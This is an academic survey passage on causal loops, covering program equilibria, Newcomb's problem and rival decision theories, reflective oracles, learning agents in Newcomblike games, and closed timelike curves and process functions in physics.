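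With shared random numbers, these programs can reach nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile programs can. Any payoffs the players could achieve in the game are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold that player to. Without shared random numbers, the programs can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, because each player's payoff there is a sum of separate contributions from the three actions. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, simulation without shared random numbers can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Exactly which ones it can reach is an open question.

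*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every Nash equilibrium of the original game without random choices remains an equilibrium in the program game, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. Provability or a small ε determines what two given programs do, but the players still have to choose which programs to submit.

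## An agent and a predictor that model each other

When two programs read each other's code, each predicts the other. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, one side predicts and the other then acts. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases forecasts the choice, puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the forecast is one-boxing, and leaves.

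### The agent's procedure as a common cause

Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor forecasts its choice by running a copy. Let a be the agent's decision procedure, which equals 1 if it one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. Let P be the prediction, C the content of the opaque box (1 if full, 0 if empty) and A the action:

- P = a
- C = P
- A = a

If the agent learns nothing about the prediction before choosing, this model is acyclic. The procedure is a common cause of the prediction and the action, and no arrow leads from the action to the box.

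If someone rewrites the agent's procedure before the predictor runs the copy, the content of the box changes. If someone seizes the agent's hand after the predictor has left, the content does not change. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about which of these interventions an agent should imagine while deliberating. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a procedure that one-boxes earns $990,000 on average, and one that two-boxes earns $11,000. But if the probability that the box is full is the same whatever the agent does, two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

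MacDermott and colleagues express the main decision theories as operations on a mechanised graph, in which the decision rule is a variable. Causal decision theory sets the action and recommends two-boxing. Functional decision theory sets the rule and recommends one-boxing. Evidential decision theory instead treats the action as an observation, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction, and it also recommends one-boxing.

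### A loop through a visible box

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The procedure is now a policy, where a(1) is what the agent does on seeing a full box and a(0) is what it does on seeing an empty one. The content affects the action, since A = a(C). If the predictor is always right about the action, then C = A. Together these give

C = a(C),

so the content must be a fixed point of the agent's policy. There are four policies, and the equation has one solution for two of them, two solutions for another and none for the last.

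The loop disappears once we specify how the predictor works. The predictor must show its copy of the agent either a full box or an empty one. The table lists the solutions of the equation, followed by the box's content and the agent's winnings under each kind of predictor.

| Policy | Solutions of C = a(C) | Copy sees a full box: C = a(1) | Copy sees an empty box: C = a(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always one-box | one: full | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
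| always two-box | one: empty | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| one-box only if full | two: full or empty | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| one-box only if empty | none | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |

In the third row, both predictors forecast the action correctly, so the predictor's method works as a selection rule. In the last row, both are wrong. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent with this policy always makes the prediction false, so the problem isn't well defined if the predictor must be right about every agent. They solve this by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would choose on seeing a full box. That forecast depends on a(1) and not on C, so the model is acyclic and every policy has one outcome.

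Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) define the transparent problem this way in *Functional Decision Theory*. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two-boxing in front of a full box, because the agent can see the million. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing even then, because it sets a(1), which also affects whether the agent sees a full box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent two-boxes on seeing an empty box, setting a(1) to one-boxing gives $990,010 on average, and setting it to two-boxing gives $11,000.

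Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a driver who rescues a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her on reaching the city. Many people think the traveller should pay, although by then the rescue is over. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the one-boxing here to choosing a rule without considering what one has seen. A causal decision theorist who chose this way would also one-box.

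### What the arrow decides

The opaque problem has no loop unless the agent's choice depends on the content or on a guess about it. Even so, a modeller could write P = A, which makes the action an input to the prediction. For a predictor who is never wrong, this equation fits all the observations as well as the common cause does. The two models differ when someone intervenes on the action:

| Action set | Prediction depends on action | Common cause, box full | Common cause, box empty |
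|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the model has an arrow from action to prediction, do(one-box) fills the opaque box, so one-boxing wins more money. Without the arrow, do(one-box) doesn't affect what is in the box, and two-boxing wins $1,000 more whether or not the box is full. Deciding whether to include the arrow therefore settles much of the dispute. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) makes a similar diagnosis using two players, Fearful and Realist. The choice and the prediction are independent in Realist's game, while Fearful's game has two stages, and the original story doesn't specify which game the agent is playing.

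*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) excludes the arrow from action to prediction because the prediction comes first, but considers an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. With that arrow, the predictor can adapt if someone changes the agent's decision theory. Without it, such a change may make the prediction inaccurate. The arrow also violates an assumption behind the paper's main optimality result, so the result no longer guarantees that the decision theory it favours is the best one.

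A few philosophers have taken the arrow from action to prediction more literally. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), Schmidt argued in 1998 that highly accurate prediction is best understood as backward causation. McKay set this idea aside in 2004 because it raises many new problems, and instead examined the possibility that the predictor cheats.

### The causal objection and three replies

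Causal decision theorists object that the opaque box is already full or empty, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. These theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrational people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one shouldn't imagine the action changing while the procedure that produces it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. The predictor's model of the agent is like a second calculator computing the same sum. If the agent's procedure gave a different answer, so would the model, without any signal travelling back in time.

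Functional decision theory contrasts the predictor with an imaginary lesion that causes both lung cancer and a liking for smoking, where smoking itself is harmless. Refraining from smoking doesn't remove the lesion, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't compute the agent's decision. The theory therefore recommends smoking in the lesion case and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory gives both problems the same graph, with a common cause and no arrow from the action to the cancer or the million dollars.

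The output of a fixed procedure on a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would follow. They assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the procedure, and they call learning such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same criticism. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here", which could be true or false. This amounts to treating a as a variable in the acyclic model.

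Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, defends one-boxing within causal decision theory. He adds the agent's decision to the graph as a separate variable that causes the action. If the decision also causes the prediction, deciding to one-box has the better effects. Removing the decision from the graph leaves an arrow from action to prediction, which Spohn calls a shadow arrow because it stands for a hidden common cause, not backward causation. Bongers and colleagues' method of hiding a variable would instead leave a two-headed arrow between action and prediction, so do(one-box) would have no effect on the box's contents. The shadow arrow therefore shows what would follow if the agent decided differently, not if someone else forced the action.

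Spohn's argument requires the decision to come before the prediction. He suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without considering the question. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. *When to take one box, when to take two* instead requires that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. Spohn's graph fits that version only if the later thinking can't change the agent's mind. Ellery Eells had placed the common cause further back, so that it influences both the decision and the prediction. On his account, agents who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing about the prediction from their action, so they should two-box.

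Roland Poellinger adds a new kind of link to causal graphs. According to a reader's comment on the essay *agency is time travel*, this link, the "epistemic contour", has no direction and joins the agent's action to the prediction. The do-operator cuts the arrows into the action but leaves this link in place, so the box is full under do(one-box). This represents the one-boxer's reasoning without a backward causal arrow. But the modeller still has to justify drawing the link to a predictor and not to a lesion, because Poellinger's graph, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, takes this judgement as an input.

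*agency is time travel* proposes to remove the loop by distinguishing an action from an abstract model of it. The abstract model comes before the boxes are filled, and the physical action comes after. The essay concedes that Pearl's framework handles this badly. An abstract description is a function of the detailed one, so the usual arrow would run from the detailed action to its abstract version, the wrong direction for this purpose.

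### An agent that can simulate its predictor

An agent with far more computing power than the predictor can run the predictor's program and learn what the opaque box contains. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But a predictor too weak to run the agent may still foresee this reasoning and leave the box empty, in which case the agent's extra computing power costs it nearly a million dollars.

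*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. One side uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the natural numbers is true.

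In the successful version, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length. The agent can prove that it one-boxes if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does:

- If Peano arithmetic proves it, then it is true, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound.
- If the agent one-boxes, Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing the agent's search step by step, because that search is finite.

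The agent therefore has a proof that one-boxing leads to a full box. It one-boxes and receives the million.

The other version swaps the two kinds of search, so the predictor's search is now finite. The agent can therefore trace that search in Peano arithmetic and prove what the box contains. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing gives $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best result the agent can prove is that two-boxing gives $1,000. The agent two-boxes in both cases, and the predictor proves this and leaves the box empty.

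A reader commented that two-boxing may be right here, because the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the reader was still worried that the agent can prove that one-boxing gives $0 and can't prove that it gives $1,000,000. An agent that settled on one-boxing before tracing the predictor could do better, if the predictor could prove this. This resembles a Stackelberg game, in which one player can gain by committing to a choice before the other responds.

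### Death in Damascus and ratifiable choices

Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death had predicted that he would flee. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this story a standard test for decision theories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

Let q be the agent's probability of staying in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly, so q is also the probability that he will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory treats his location as fixed when it compares the actions:

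- staying is worth 1,000,000(1 − q)
- fleeing is worth 1,000,000q − 1,000

Whether the agent expects to stay or flee, the other option looks better. Decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if it is still the best one once the agent has made it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here, whereas in Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is.

The agent's expectation affects its choice, and the choice should match the expectation. This loop has no solution if q must be 0 or 1. If q can take any value between them, the loop has a solution at q = 0.5005, where the two options are equally good. James Joyce describes a way of deliberating that ends at this point. An agent can reach it by raising q slightly whenever staying looks better and lowering it slightly whenever fleeing does. An agent that becomes certain of the better option after every comparison will switch between the cities forever.

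Yudkowsky and Soares object that the balanced agent still dies. It flees nearly half the time, which wastes $1,000, and it wrongly calculates its chance of survival as about a half. If it were offered, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, the coin would give it a real chance of a half. But the agent calculates that acting on the coin is worth $499,500, no more than it already expects, so it refuses to pay. Functional decision theory recommends staying, since Death will be wherever the agent goes, and buying the coin if it is offered.

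This criticism applies if Death foresees the result of the agent's randomising. If Death knows only the probabilities, randomising gives the agent an even chance of survival. As with the visible box, the answer depends on what the predictor takes as input.

### Reflective oracles

Perfect predictors are harder to define when both sides are machines that predict each other. In matching pennies, two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never halt. Giving them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, doesn't help, because the oracle can't in general predict machines that use it.

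*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle that may answer at random. A machine can ask the oracle whether another machine M, which may also use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

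This avoids a contradiction even for a machine that queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the machine would always return 1. The probability is therefore exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all machines that return 0 or 1 and halt with probability one.

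The visible-box agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty is a machine of this kind. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle whether the agent will one-box with probability above 1/2, and fills the box if the answer is yes. The oracle then answers yes half the time, so half of all boxes are full. Although the oracle is right about the probability, the predictor is wrong about every action. Randomising gives the loop a solution but does not make an accurate predictor possible.

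Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent with two options runs this test on a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

where u(1) and u(0) are the payoffs of its options. The program may have to run the other agents to find these payoffs. The agent asks the oracle whether the program returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, which is true exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff, and follows the answer. In the game where two firms consider opening a shop in a small town, the probability for each firm is 0.875 − p/2, where p is the probability that the other firm opens. It is above 1/2 if p is below 3/4, as it should be.

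Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. The shop game has three equilibria, so some oracles make only firm 1 open, others make only firm 2 open, and others make each firm open with probability 3/4. The oracle therefore acts as a selection rule, and its definition doesn't determine which one. The agents also have to consult the same oracle. If firm 1 used an oracle that selects firm 1, and firm 2 used one that selects firm 2, both would open and lose money.

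### Agents that learn by trial and error

A learning agent may not model its predictor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their environments, the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In their example, a careful manoeuvre by a self-driving car may be safe on any one day, but other drivers may cut these cars off if they learn that the cars are always careful.

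In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the clear box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, so one-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every x, so an agent that keeps trying both actions can settle only on two-boxing every time, which earns 5. The agent compares actions while its policy is nearly constant, so in effect it intervenes on the action rather than the policy.

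Bell and colleagues prove that if such agents keep exploring and their estimates become accurate, they can converge only to ratifiable policies. Agents that stop exploring satisfy only a weaker condition, that the actions they still take are equally good. They could therefore settle on one-boxing without finding out that two-boxing would pay more. Bell and colleagues also use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the changes of state depend continuously on the policy.

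A learning agent may not reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't converge to it, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. A softmax agent chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and a setting called the temperature determines how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling schedules in an asymmetric version of the game, where the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax agent converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

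They also construct a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which even slow cooling fails. Its only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, but learning pushes the agent away from that policy when it gets close. In another game, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always uses the same probabilities as the agent, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In the five runs shown, an agent with 1% exploration cycled between the actions in longer and longer swings. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of agent can converge in this game, but they have not proved it.

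They suggest that an agent could avoid these failures by estimating the value of a whole policy instead of the value of each action. In Newcomb's problem, the estimate would be 5 + 5x, which is highest at x = 1. They note that it is unclear how practical this would be.

Learning agents can also model each other explicitly. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players will actually do. This is hard to achieve when the others are equally complex learners. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to define a class of environments that includes the agents who reason about that class. Bayesian agents may still play badly in an unknown environment, but agents that use Thompson sampling, which means acting on hypotheses drawn at random according to their current probabilities, approach an equilibrium in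 which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) considers whether real agents could resemble those that use reflective oracles. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate their answers by revising its guesses until they settle. The paper suggests this makes the agents' beliefs at least distantly plausible for humans, but calls the assumption that all players share one oracle hard to justify. It also leaves open to what extent reflective oracles are the only solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

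### Arguments for and against a cyclic model

A randomised trial is the clearest test of an arrow from action to prediction. MacDermott and colleagues describe one in which researchers give agents facing Newcomb's problem randomly assigned actions that the predictor can't foresee. The box would be full as often for agents told to one-box as for those told to two-box, so the model with P = A would be wrong. If the researchers instead assigned whole programs before the predictor examined them, the box would be full for the one-boxing programs. The common-cause model predicts both results without a loop.

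The best argument for the cyclic model is that people may know that a predictor is reliable without knowing how it works. The equation C = a(C) expresses what they know. It also shows that no predictor can be reliable about an agent that one-boxes only on seeing an empty box. But it does not determine the result for an agent that one-boxes only on seeing a full box, because that depends on what the predictor shows the copy. The two proof-searching versions of Newcomb's problem show the same limitation. Both satisfy C = A, but the box is full in one and empty in the other, depending on which side can trace the other's search.

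*agency is time travel* treats the loop as an important part of the structure when two FairBots cooperate, because each agent's cooperation in some sense causes the other's. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could also model two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma as causing each other's policies, but they take the viewpoint of one agent instead. For FairBots, the proofs are needed to determine the outcome because the loop alone does not.

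Loops are easier to defend in models of deliberation and learning, because influence does travel around them over time. The learner's policy changes the rewards, the rewards change its estimates, and the estimates change its policy. An intervention in this loop has a clear meaning. If an engineer fixes the policy at one-boxing 90% of the time, the estimates settle at 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. When the engineer stops fixing the policy, the agent drifts back towards two-boxing. The cyclic model correctly identifies the policies at which such an agent could settle, but the Repellor Problem shows that the agent may never reach them, as in the market where sellers set their price from the last quantity sold.

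## Time travel and closed causal loops

A learning agent influences its own future choices over many successive rounds, whereas a time traveller's loop happens only once. In 1949, Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations of general relativity in which a traveller who always moves forward in their own time can still return to their own past. Physicists call such a path a closed timelike curve, and nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, no acyclic process in time underlies the loop, and a cyclic model would describe it directly. *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (Baumeler and Tselentis, 2020) stresses that such a loop is a constraint between a process's input and output, not a map applied repeatedly.

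### The grandfather and the book without an author

A traveller goes back to kill their grandfather before he has any children. Let K be 1 if the killing happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the grandfather dies, the traveller is never born and nobody kills him. If he lives, the traveller is born, goes back and kills him. The loop is therefore

K = 1 − K,

which has no solution when K must be 0 or 1.

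In another story, told by Baumeler and Tselentis, someone wakes up to find a book by the bed with the proof of a famous mathematical problem. Later they travel back and leave the same book by the same bed. If X is the text of the book, the loop is X = X, and every text is a solution. Nothing explains why the book contains this proof rather than a proof of something else. A physical object is harder to fit into such a loop than a text, because objects wear out. If X is instead the condition of a watch, which declines by a small amount w on the way round, the equation is X = X − w, which has no solution unless someone restores the watch.

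The physicist Igor Novikov proposed that only consistent histories occur on a closed timelike curve, and that the laws of physics in any small region are the same whether or not such a curve exists elsewhere. Kip Thorne and his colleagues tested the idea on paper with a billiard ball that enters a time machine and comes out on course to knock its younger self away from the entrance. They always found a consistent history. For example, the older ball can strike the younger one a glancing blow, and the slight deflection this causes is why the blow is only glancing. A collision can vary in strength, unlike a yes-or-no variable such as K. But for some starting conditions they found infinitely many consistent histories, so the problem there is too many solutions, as with the book, rather than none, as with the grandfather.

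### What a time traveller can do

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), by David Lewis, is the best-known philosophical defence of time travel. In it, Tim goes back to 1921 to kill his grandfather, who in fact lived until 1957. According to the argument against time travel, this story is contradictory because Tim both can and can't kill his grandfather. He can because he has a good rifle, a steady hand and a clear view. He can't because his grandfather survived 1921, and nobody can make it true that he both survived and didn't.

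Lewis replies that the word "can" has a different sense in each premise. Something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. A person who has never studied Finnish can speak it in the sense that, unlike an ape, they have a suitable larynx and brain, but they can't speak it in the sense that matters to someone who needs an interpreter. Killing the grandfather is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle and aim, but not with a larger set of facts that includes the grandfather's survival. Neither sense makes both premises true. Lewis adds that an ordinary gunman who fails to kill a man in 1921 is in the same position.

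To put this into equations, let T be 1 if Tim travels back and G be 1 if his gun works:

- K = T × G
- T = 1 − K

If G = 1, there is no solution. If G = 0, there is exactly one, in which Tim travels back and his grandfather lives. In Lewis's consistent histories, the gun jams, or Tim slips or loses his nerve. Lewis thereby shows that the story is possible, but he doesn't assign probabilities to these histories. If G is an exogenous variable that equals 1 with positive probability, the model has no solution under the definition of Bongers and colleagues, which requires a solution to preserve the distribution of G. Paul Horwich made a related argument in 1987. If many travellers tried to kill their younger selves or their ancestors, every attempt would have to fail through some accident, and we have good reason not to expect so many coincidences. His argument makes frequent trips of this kind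 improbable but not impossible.

Kadri Vihvelin objected in 1996 that a person can do something only if they would succeed, at least sometimes, if they tried. Tim fails in every consistent history, so by this standard he can't kill his grandfather in the ordinary sense of "can". Nikk Effingham takes the opposite view in *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020), arguing that Tim is able to do something impossible, although it will never happen. All three philosophers agree that Tim never succeeds.

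### Can causation run in a circle?

Lewis also accepted loops like that of the book. He argued that each event in the loop has a cause and only the loop as a whole has no explanation. Most people accept that the Big Bang, or the decay of a particular atom, has no explanation either. So a loop isn't impossible just because it has no explanation, though there are other arguments that such loops are impossible.

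One argument against causal loops, which Ryan Wasserman discusses in *Paradoxes of Time Travel* (2018), starts from the premises that causation is transitive and that nothing causes itself. If A causes B and B causes A, then by transitivity A causes A, which the other premise rules out. Transitivity fails if we define causes by interventions. In Halpern's three-variable loop, setting B changes C and setting C changes A, but setting B never changes A. The premise that nothing causes itself is also hard to state in terms of interventions, because setting A removes A's own equation. Someone who defines causes by interventions therefore has little reason to accept the argument.

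Hugh Mellor argues in *Real Time II* (1998) that causal loops are impossible because they can require contradictory frequencies. On his account, a cause C gives its effect E a certain chance, and E would have a different chance without C. He assumes that the chances in one direction are logically independent of those in the other, and that the frequencies in a long series of similar cases match the chances (the law of large numbers). Suppose, for example, that E has a chance of 0.8 with C and 0.2 without it, while C has a chance of 0.6 with E and 0.4 without it. In a long series of such loops, C and E would each have to occur half the time. Of the loops with C, 80% should also contain E, so 40% of all loops should contain both. But of the loops with E, 60% should also contain C, so 30% of all loops should contain both.

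Phil Dowe replied in 2001 that it would be better to give up the independence of the chances than to give up loops. The contradiction disappears if C also has a chance of 0.8 with E and 0.2 without it, because both calculations then give 40%. In general, the chances are consistent only if C multiplies the odds of E by the same factor as E multiplies the odds of C. In the contradictory case, the factors were 16 and 2.25. The argument against loops therefore excludes many combinations of chances, but not every loop.

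Joseph Berkovitz, also in 2001, rejected the step from chances to frequencies. In a loop, E influences whether C occurs, so the cases in which C occurs are a biased sample for measuring C's effect on E. The same problem arose in the market example, where buyers took 2 units less for every unit that someone added to the price, but a regression on observed prices had a slope of −1/2. If 0.8 is the chance that E would have if someone brought about C from outside the loop, the frequency of E among loops that contain C may not be 0.8. This is the stronger reply for anyone who takes causal claims to be about interventions.

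Poole and Crowley's theorem shows a difficulty that neither reply resolves. If all four chances lie strictly between 0 and 1, and independent disturbances determine how C and E respond to each other, the equations have no solution for some combinations of disturbances. This happens about 12% of the time with the first set of chances and about 5% with Dowe's repaired set. These combinations could not occur in a consistent world, so the disturbances could not be independent. Loops with such chances remain possible, but they require the kind of coincidence that Horwich thought we should not expect.

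### Deutsch's loops and post-selected loops

Physicists have proposed rules that give probabilities for such loops. David Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum Mechanics near Closed Timelike Lines*, requires a system's state when it arrives in the past to be the same as its state when it leaves the future, and he allows that state to be a mixture. In the grandfather loop, let p be the probability that K = 1. Going round the loop turns p into 1 − p, so p must be 1/2. If a loop has finitely many possible values, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some distribution is unchanged by going round the loop, and Deutsch proved the same for quantum states. In the book loop, every distribution over texts is unchanged, and he selects the most even one.

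The answer p = 1/2 is not a solution in the sense of an SCM, because K and 1 − K have the same distribution but no single history has K = 1 − K. Deutsch relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the traveller leaves one history and arrives in another, so Tim kills a man in a history where Tim himself is never born. Baumeler and Tselentis remark that any inconsistent loop becomes consistent if we may add parallel universes. In their view, Novikov's principle is trivial unless it also requires local physics to stay the same.

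In 2011, Seth Lloyd and his co-authors proposed another rule, which keeps only the histories in which what arrives in the past matches what leaves the future, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The probability rule of Ferradini and colleagues works the same way, and their companion paper, *Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem*, uses it to give these post-selected loops a causal graph. For K = 1 − K alone, the rule gives no answer because there is no history to keep, but it does give one if Tim's gun sometimes jams. The table compares the two accounts for a gun that normally jams 1% of the time.

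| | Deutsch | Post-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Tim's gun jams | 1% | 100% |
| Tim travels back | 50.3% | 100% |
| the grandfather dies | 49.7% | never |

Under Deutsch's rule, Tim's probability p of travelling back must satisfy p = 1 − 0.99p. Post-selection discards the histories in which the gun works, because they are inconsistent, so the gun is certain to jam even if it normally jams only once in a billion shots. Lloyd and his co-authors simulated the paradox in the laboratory with photons by discarding the runs that did not meet the post-selection condition.

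In *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025) object that the two models avoid paradox only by giving up either Novikov's principle about local physics or people's freedom to act as they choose. The gun example shows the drawback of post-selection, since a device that rarely fails elsewhere always fails near a loop, and nobody can build one that is certain to work.

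### Loops that leave everyone free to act

The physicists Ämin Baumeler and Stefan Wolf looked for loops that cause no contradiction or ambiguity, whatever the people in them do. In their setting, each person sits in a separate closed room, receives one message, does anything at all with it, and sends one message out. A fixed rule turns the messages sent into the messages received. The rule is a process function if there is exactly one consistent outcome for every combination of actions the people might choose.

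With one person, the rule must be a constant, so what she receives can't depend on what she sends. Suppose instead that she receives the same bit, 0 or 1, that she sends. If she passes it on unchanged, both values are consistent, and if she reverses it, neither is. Baumeler and Tselentis prove that if people can act so that no outcome is consistent, they can also act so that several are, and vice versa. Anyone who holds that people are free to act therefore can't accept the book loop as harmless and reject only the grandfather loop.

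When a process function links two people, Alice and Bob, one of them always receives a fixed message, which doesn't depend on what the other sends. To see why when the messages are bits, suppose that each person's message did depend on what the other sends. Each bit would then arrive either unchanged or reversed. If Alice passes on the bit she receives, Bob can copy or reverse his so that the total number of reversals is odd. No outcome is then consistent, which a process function doesn't allow. Dourdent and colleagues report that the result holds for messages of any size, so Alice and Bob always act in a definite order.

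With three people this is no longer true. Alice receives x and sends a, Bob receives y and sends b, and Carol receives z and sends c, all of them bits:

- x = 1 if c = 1 and b = 0, and x = 0 otherwise
- y = 1 if a = 1 and c = 0, and y = 0 otherwise
- z = 1 if b = 1 and a = 0, and z = 0 otherwise

Each of the three parties sends a message that depends on the messages from the other two, so no party comes first. The table shows the only consistent outcome for each of four combinations of actions.

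| What they do | Received (x, y, z) | Sent (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| all three copy | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| all three reverse | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Alice always sends 1, the others copy | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Alice reverses, Bob copies, Carol always sends 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the third row Alice's 1 reaches Bob, and in the last row Carol's 1 reaches Alice.

Every combination works. If Alice sends 0, Bob receives 0 and Carol receives whatever Bob sends. Alice then receives a 1 exactly when Bob answers 0 with 0 and Carol answers 0 with 1. If Alice sends 1, Carol receives 0 and Bob receives the reverse of whatever Carol sends. Alice again receives a 1 exactly when Carol answers 0 with 1 and Bob answers 0 with 0. Alice therefore receives the same value whatever she sends. That value determines her reply, and her reply determines the order of the other two, with Bob before Carol if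 she sends 0 and Carol before Bob if she sends 1. Everything therefore has exactly one value for each of the 64 combinations of actions. A signal can't travel all the way round because it blocks the next step. When Alice's 1 reaches Bob, for example, it also makes Carol receive 0 whatever Bob sends.

Baumeler, Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice*, prove that reversible interactions can produce any dynamics of this kind, so process functions don't require the loss of information. Tobar and Costa (2020), in *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, extend the analysis from three regions of spacetime to any number, and find several distinct processes that only time travel could produce. In the three-person example, Alice can't decide alone who hears from her, because Bob hears from her only if Carol sends 0, and Carol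 hears from her only if Bob sends 1. Mejdoub and Vanrietvelde (2025), in *Unilateral determination of causal order in a cyclic process*, construct a process in which any participant can be put in a position to choose, on her own, to have any other participant in her future.

The three-person process would also help with an ordinary laboratory task. Three people each hold one of three particles, which together are in one of eight known quantum states, and they want to identify the state. Each particle needs one of two measurements, and the right one depends on the other two particles. If the three people can only exchange ordinary messages, someone has to measure first without knowing which measurement to use, so they can't always succeed. Ravi Kunjwal and Baumeler showed that the three-person process always sends each person the bit that selects the right measurement. Conversely, a laboratory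 that measures all three particles together can reproduce the process's communication in a quantum circuit. Dourdent and colleagues generalise this correspondence to any number of people and any size of message.

### Why perfect interventions are a weaker test

The model X = Y, Y = −X has exactly one solution after every perfect intervention, but not after a soft intervention that reverses the sign of one response. To treat the model as a process, let Alice receive the number Bob sends, and let Bob receive the negative of the number Alice sends. If Alice copies the number she receives and Bob reverses the sign of his, every number is consistent. The rule is therefore not a process function, which the two-person result also implies.

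A perfect intervention describes an agent who ignores the inputs they receive. A process function must also allow for every way an agent could react to those inputs, meaning every soft intervention that uses the same inputs. This matters for time travel because the grandfather paradox requires a traveller whose actions depend on the past they are trying to change.

A ring of three people shows the same gap. Suppose Alice receives what Carol sends, Bob receives what Alice sends, and Carol receives what Bob sends. Fixing any one person's message leaves a chain with a definite order, so the ring passes every test that holds messages constant. Yet if all three people copy the bit they receive, both values of the bit are consistent, and if one of them flips it while the others copy, neither value is. *What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) uses this ring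 to show that an earlier criterion, which fixed one person's message at a time, misses loops that pass through everybody.

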